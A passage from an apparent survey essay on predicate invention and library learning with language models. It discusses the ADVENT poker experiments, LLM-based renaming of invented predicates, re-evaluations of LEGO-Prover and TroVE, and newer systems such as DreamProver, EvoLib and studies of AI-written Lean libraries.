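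| Royal flush | 63% | 34% |

One pair comes first, when the pool is still empty, so its six-point difference must be chance. The drop on flush is only three trials out of 35, which makes it weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that irrelevant predicates distracted the models. The gains on straight flush and royal flush are ten or eleven trials each, and they have a clear explanation. Here are two of the invented predicates in poker terms, where `\=` means "differs from":

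```
has_duplicate_rank(H) :-
    exist_card(H,C1), exist_card(H,C2), C1 \= C2,
    rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R).

has_consecutive_ranks(H) :-
    min_rank(H,Min), max_rank(H,Max), Max =:= Min + 4,
    not has_duplicate_rank(H).
```

A model invented the first predicate for the poker hand one pair. The second, "has_consecutive_ranks", was invented for a straight and calls the first, because five different ranks that span only four steps must be consecutive. The rule for a straight flush combines "has_consecutive_ranks" with "has_all_same_suit", which was invented for a flush. Few of the systems in earlier sections reused predicates across tasks to build new ones in this way, and the resulting definitions are easy to read.

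Aleph scored zero partly because its background knowledge had no predicate for "these cards are different". Without fixed positions, Aleph can write that card C1 and card C2 have the same rank, but C1 and C2 may be the same card, so the rule is true of every hand. With the missing predicate, it could probably have learned one pair directly. Straight is a fairer test because it also needs comparison, addition and negation.

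Aleph also cannot invent predicates at all. The experiment shows that invention by a language model is better than no invention, and leaves open whether it is better than invention by search. NOPI, which can invent a predicate and negate it, would have been an interesting rival. There was also no setting in which the language model wrote the final rule by itself. For one pair, Aleph's whole contribution was

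```
one_pair(H) :- has_duplicate_rank(H).
```

and the language model had already solved the task. (This rule is also true of a full house. The negative examples for each concept came only from lower-ranked hands, so nothing in the data contradicted it.) Aleph did more for straight. It added a clause for ten, jack, queen, king and ace, which the invented predicate misses because it counts the ace as 1.

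The misleading story hid the game better than neutral names did. When the researchers asked a model what the disguised data described, it consistently named the train puzzle and never poker. When they had only replaced the names of suit and rank with neutral ones such as X₁ and X₂, the model identified poker immediately. But the story did not hide ideas such as "two things have the same number" and "these numbers are consecutive", which appear thousands of times in any model's training data, whatever the objects are.

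### Naming an invented predicate

ADVENT passes its whole pool of predicates to the model, which relies on their names to decide which old ones suit a new task. Metagol and POPPI produce names like "inv1", so someone has to work out what the predicates mean. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* tests whether language models can supply meaningful names afterwards. The researchers removed names from sets of rules and had seven models suggest replacements, three times each. Each model then chose its best suggestion, and four models and 14 people scored the choices.

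The stronger models did well on familiar rules. All seven models named "coauthors", and six named "parent" in the grandparent program. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Command R+ named every predicate in a longer set of family relations. On 16 arithmetic predicates, the two OpenAI models named nearly all, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 named nine. The researchers also created a new task about one-way and two-way roads, in which Popper invented a predicate for a single step from one place to another. Four of six models gave it a suitable name, such as "direct_connection".

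Models were worse at judging names. For a predicate that means "X is a divisor of Y", most suggestions amounted to "divisible", which reverses the relation. The model judges preferred these suggestions, while the human judges chose "isDivisor". A wrong name like "divisible" doesn't change the rules, but it could mislead a person or another language model that reuses the predicate without reading its definition.

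The hardest case was a real dataset about chemicals that cause mutations, with 24 names to restore. The researchers call this attempt unsuccessful and could not judge many of the suggestions without a chemist. They had removed nearly every name, which left few clues. Still, the method worked best on rules that most readers could have named themselves, which are also the rules most likely to have appeared in the models' training data.

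### Saved once, used once

A library is useful only if later solutions call code saved from earlier ones. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether this happened in two systems whose libraries had been reported to improve results.

LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs of competition problems and saves lemmas, smaller proved results that larger proofs can use. It learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts for its successful proofs, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. Counting any solution that mentioned a lemma's name raised the total to six. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then gave each problem its own library, so nothing could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original.

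The other system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions. For each question it makes 15 attempts, five of which may use the library, and chooses the answer by majority vote. After 3,201 questions, its libraries held 15 functions. Correct solutions reused "is_prime" twice and "is_perfect_square" once. When the researchers replaced the five library attempts with other attempts, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

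Both systems had nevertheless beaten their baselines, probably because they used more computation. TroVE's paper reported 20% accuracy, against 12% for the same model without a library. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave the plain model 15 attempts, the same number as TroVE, and it reached 24% (*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, 2025). They also fixed an error in how TroVE chose its final answer, which raised TroVE's accuracy to 25%. The remaining difference was not significant.

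In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) re-examined LEGO-Prover, whose designers had argued that a lemma can help as an example to copy from even if no proof calls it. The researchers measured what share of a lemma's words would have to change for the lemma to appear inside a solution. Lemmas from the prompt resembled the resulting solution more than other lemmas did, so the system was using them. But the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled two different solutions, meaning that each lemma helped with only one problem.

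With GPT-4o and 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover proved 29.3% of a sample of theorems, and a simpler method without a library proved 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, and on the same budget as the simpler method, LEGO-Prover proved 23.8%. With o3-mini, each LEGO-Prover attempt cost 14 times as much.

These studies used models that are now old. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also point out that the questions may have offered little to reuse, since Python's standard libraries already contain what the questions have in common. The models may also have little use for a saved "is_prime" simply because they can rewrite it in a few lines, which is hardly more work than finding the saved copy. A saved predicate could turn an impossible search into an easy one for Metagol, but a saved function helps a language model only if it is hard to write or get right.

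### Where models do reuse their libraries

Proved lemmas meet that condition better than short Python functions, if they are general enough. Xujie Si, who co-wrote the two critical papers on LEGO-Prover, also worked on *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system designed to produce such lemmas. It borrows DreamCoder's alternation between solving tasks and improving a library. While "awake", it tries to prove 100 training theorems and splits the difficult ones into smaller steps. While "asleep", it groups similar steps, and a language model proposes general lemmas for each group. DreamProver keeps only lemmas that have a proof and resemble a theorem in the group. When the library is full, it removes the least-used lemmas, which keeps the library below 100 entries.

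On theorems it had not seen, DreamProver used 58% of its lemmas, and 71% of its successful proofs used at least one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it proved 181 of 303 theorems across six test sets, compared with 136 for Hilbert, an earlier system that splits up theorems but keeps no library between them. DreamProver used about half as many tokens as Hilbert. That count is per test problem, so it probably leaves out the tokens used to learn the library, and someone with only a few theorems to prove might not save any.

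Software verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, gives a similar result. *VeriBase* (2026) reports on 661 successful solutions by language models with access to a library gathered from earlier solutions. Of these, 173 cited a saved theorem and 117 cited saved code. Both figures are minimums because the count includes only references by full name. One saved function, which finds the largest number in a list, came from a puzzle about how many people are in a waiting room at once. Another task was to remove one interval from a set so that the rest cover as much as possible. GLM 5.2 ran out of time without the library, but finished in 213 seconds when it could use the function and two theorems about it.

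Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, address the question of which items deserve a place. Their system, EvoLib, saves functions, solved sub-problems and short lessons about past mistakes. It rates an item partly by how much better the model does with the item in its prompt:

value = log(average score with the item) − log(average score without it)

If attempts with the item average 0.6 and those without it average 0.5, the value is log 1.2, or about 0.18. EvoLib averages this value over many tasks and shows the model highly rated items more often. The model grades its own work, for instance with tests it wrote, so the ratings don't require known correct answers. EvoLib beat other methods that used the same amount of compute, which addresses the main criticism of LEGO-Prover and TroVE. Sharing items between problems contributed to its gains.

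Execution matters for libraries as it did for ADVENT's predicates. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for an AI agent. When three agents wrote their own skills before attempting a task, they solved 8 to 12 percentage points fewer tasks than with no skills, whereas skills written by people added 18 to 25 points. Some of the agents' skills contained confidently stated errors, and the agents never opened others. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent revised each skill after seeing how attempts with it went. The pass rate reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for self-written skills without revision. However, each of these skills serves a single task, and only the agent's procedure for improving skills carries over between tasks.

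Li and colleagues also found that human-written skills helped most in natural science, by 29 points, compared with only 12 in software engineering. This fits the idea that a saved item is valuable when the model would struggle to produce it again.

Much larger libraries show how models organise their work when they write millions of lines. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares four libraries of formal mathematics written by AI with three in which people review every contribution. All seven use the proof checker Lean. For each library, the table gives the share of text belonging to results or definitions that the library uses exactly once, the average number of facts proved inside a theorem's own proof (where no other proof can use them), and the number of items that authors marked as private to one file.

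| Library | Written by | Text used once | Facts inside each proof | Private items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 31% | 0.21 | 1% |
| CSLib | People | 36% | 0.31 | 4% |
| PhysLib | People | 43% | 0.64 | 3% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 37% | 0.81 | 17% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 42% | 0.89 | 14% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 51% | 1.61 | 19% |
| Atlas | AI | 61% | 3.22 | 37% |

In two of the four AI libraries, the amount of text used only once is within the range of the human-written libraries, so AI libraries don't have to contain more of it. All four keep more facts inside proofs than any human-written library. Their purpose may partly explain this, because a collection of one-off proofs by Mathlib's own contributors has 0.89 such facts per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. But that collection marks only 3% of its items private, so purpose doesn't explain the last column. Age may also matter,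 since people have reorganised Mathlib for years.

### Recalled or invented

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King says that language models improve the prospects for predicate invention but have not solved the problem of how a machine can change its representational language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify. He traces this problem back to AM and EURISKO, programs by Douglas Lenat from the 1970s and 1980s that generated their own concepts.

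The first half of his position is easy to accept, because ADVENT's models set each predicate's definition and number of arguments, which Metagol and differentiable ILP leave largely to the user. For the second half, the source of the proposals matters. Under Cropper and Morel's definition, "has_duplicate_rank" counts as invented even if the idea appeared in the model's training text, as it surely did. Zhang and colleagues write that DreamProver's proposed lemmas are "typically well-known theorems", which is one reason they are easy to prove.

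For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a language model recalls a predicate or invents one. A recalled predicate shortens a program just as much, and a robot doesn't need an original concept of an empty gripper. In UniPred, hiding the names of actions made learning much slower but hardly changed the success rate, so recall may sometimes save time without being essential. The difference matters in science, where the useful concept may not exist yet. ADVENT counted as successful if it found a rule people already knew, and finding such a rule is little evidence that it could find a concept nobody has written down.

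*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls this difficulty the "vocabulary gap" and distinguishes inventing new primitives from recombining supplied ones. One of its examples is negative numbers, which gave meaning to calculations that people had previously ruled out. The distinction is less sharp than it seems, because negative numbers can also be built by recombining old material. Mathematicians can define the integers as pairs of natural numbers, where (a, b) stands for a − b, and (a, b) and (c, d) count as equal when a + d = b + c. Negative numbers were valuable because people could do so much with them, so it is probably better to judge a new predicate by its uses than by what it is built from.

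The same problem arises with proofs found by AI. A proof can be new even if all its definitions are old, so solving an open problem does not by itself show that a system invented a concept. The Lean libraries offer only indirect evidence. In Lean, an author can register a structure as an instance of a general concept, such as a group, and every theorem about groups then applies to it. Asher and Pellegrino found that such registrations make up 1% to 3% of the items in the AI libraries and 5% to 11% of those in the human-written ones. The AI libraries make less use of shared concepts, but this count doesn't distinguish new concepts from familiar ones that someone has formalised.

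A better test would use concepts that cannot be in any training text. Researchers could generate these concepts at random, as Beck and Fürnkranz did for their networks of rules, and check whether a language model still proposes useful intermediate predicates. ADVENT's disguise is a step toward such a test, but it changed the story without changing the concepts.

### The vocabulary inside the network

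If a language model can produce "has_duplicate_rank" whenever a task needs it, an explicit predicate may be unnecessary. On this view, large networks already contain reusable abstractions, and writing them out as symbols only adds a step. The neglect of "is_prime" in TroVE fits this view well.

The best recent evidence for it comes from Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They gave models a description of a program, followed by a fixed piece of text that was the same for every task. After a model had read both, they blocked its access to the description and let it write the code. The strongest of 26 models still often succeeded, so the internal state at the fixed text must have contained the task. The researchers proposed that this state is roughly a sum:

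Z ≈ Z₀ + Z(function) + Z(language) + Z(strategy)

Here "function" is what the program computes, "strategy" is whether it uses recursion or a loop, and Z₀ is common to all tasks.

If this is right, it should be possible to change one part alone. Suppose a model is about to write a Haskell program that adds the digits of a number. The researchers can subtract the state for "add the digits" from the state for "multiply the digits" in several other languages, average the differences, and add the result to the Haskell state. The model should then write Haskell that multiplies the digits. Edits like this worked in most trials on three language models and a recurrent network. The researchers could also start from a prompt that specified neither function nor language and add both. In another experiment, models trained on made-up algorithms only in Python could also write them in other languages.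 This suggests that a network can acquire new internal abstractions as well as use old ones.

The evidence has limits. The edits used four tasks that the models could already do, and combining function, language and strategy was much harder than combining two of them. An older model, Pythia, showed no such structure. In a small artificial setting, two networks predicted their data equally well, but composing edits worked in 99% of trials for one and 9% for the other, so good prediction does not guarantee reusable parts. Earlier results are also mixed. Of two 2025 studies that Christensen and colleagues cite, Dumas and colleagues found that models share concepts across human languages, while Davidson and colleagues found that models represent a task largely differently depending on whether they receive instructions or examples.

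Even if networks have such abstractions, explicit predicates are easier to check. A computer can run "has_duplicate_rank" on all 2,598,960 possible poker hands and confirm that it is always right. An internal state has no definition that can be run this way, so researchers can only change it and observe what the model does, which shows that the abstraction worked in those trials. ADVENT's improvement from 58% to 80% depended on this difference, because Prolog could execute each proposal separately and show the model where that proposal failed. Different systems can also share explicit predicates. Aleph used predicates that a language model had written, and any Lean user can build on a lemma from someone else's library without trusting its author.

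A precise predicate can still be wrong. "Two cards have the same suit" was precise, but it was the wrong predicate for a pair. Both good and bad proposals presumably come from the model's internal abstractions, and writing a proposal down as a predicate lets us test whether it is right.
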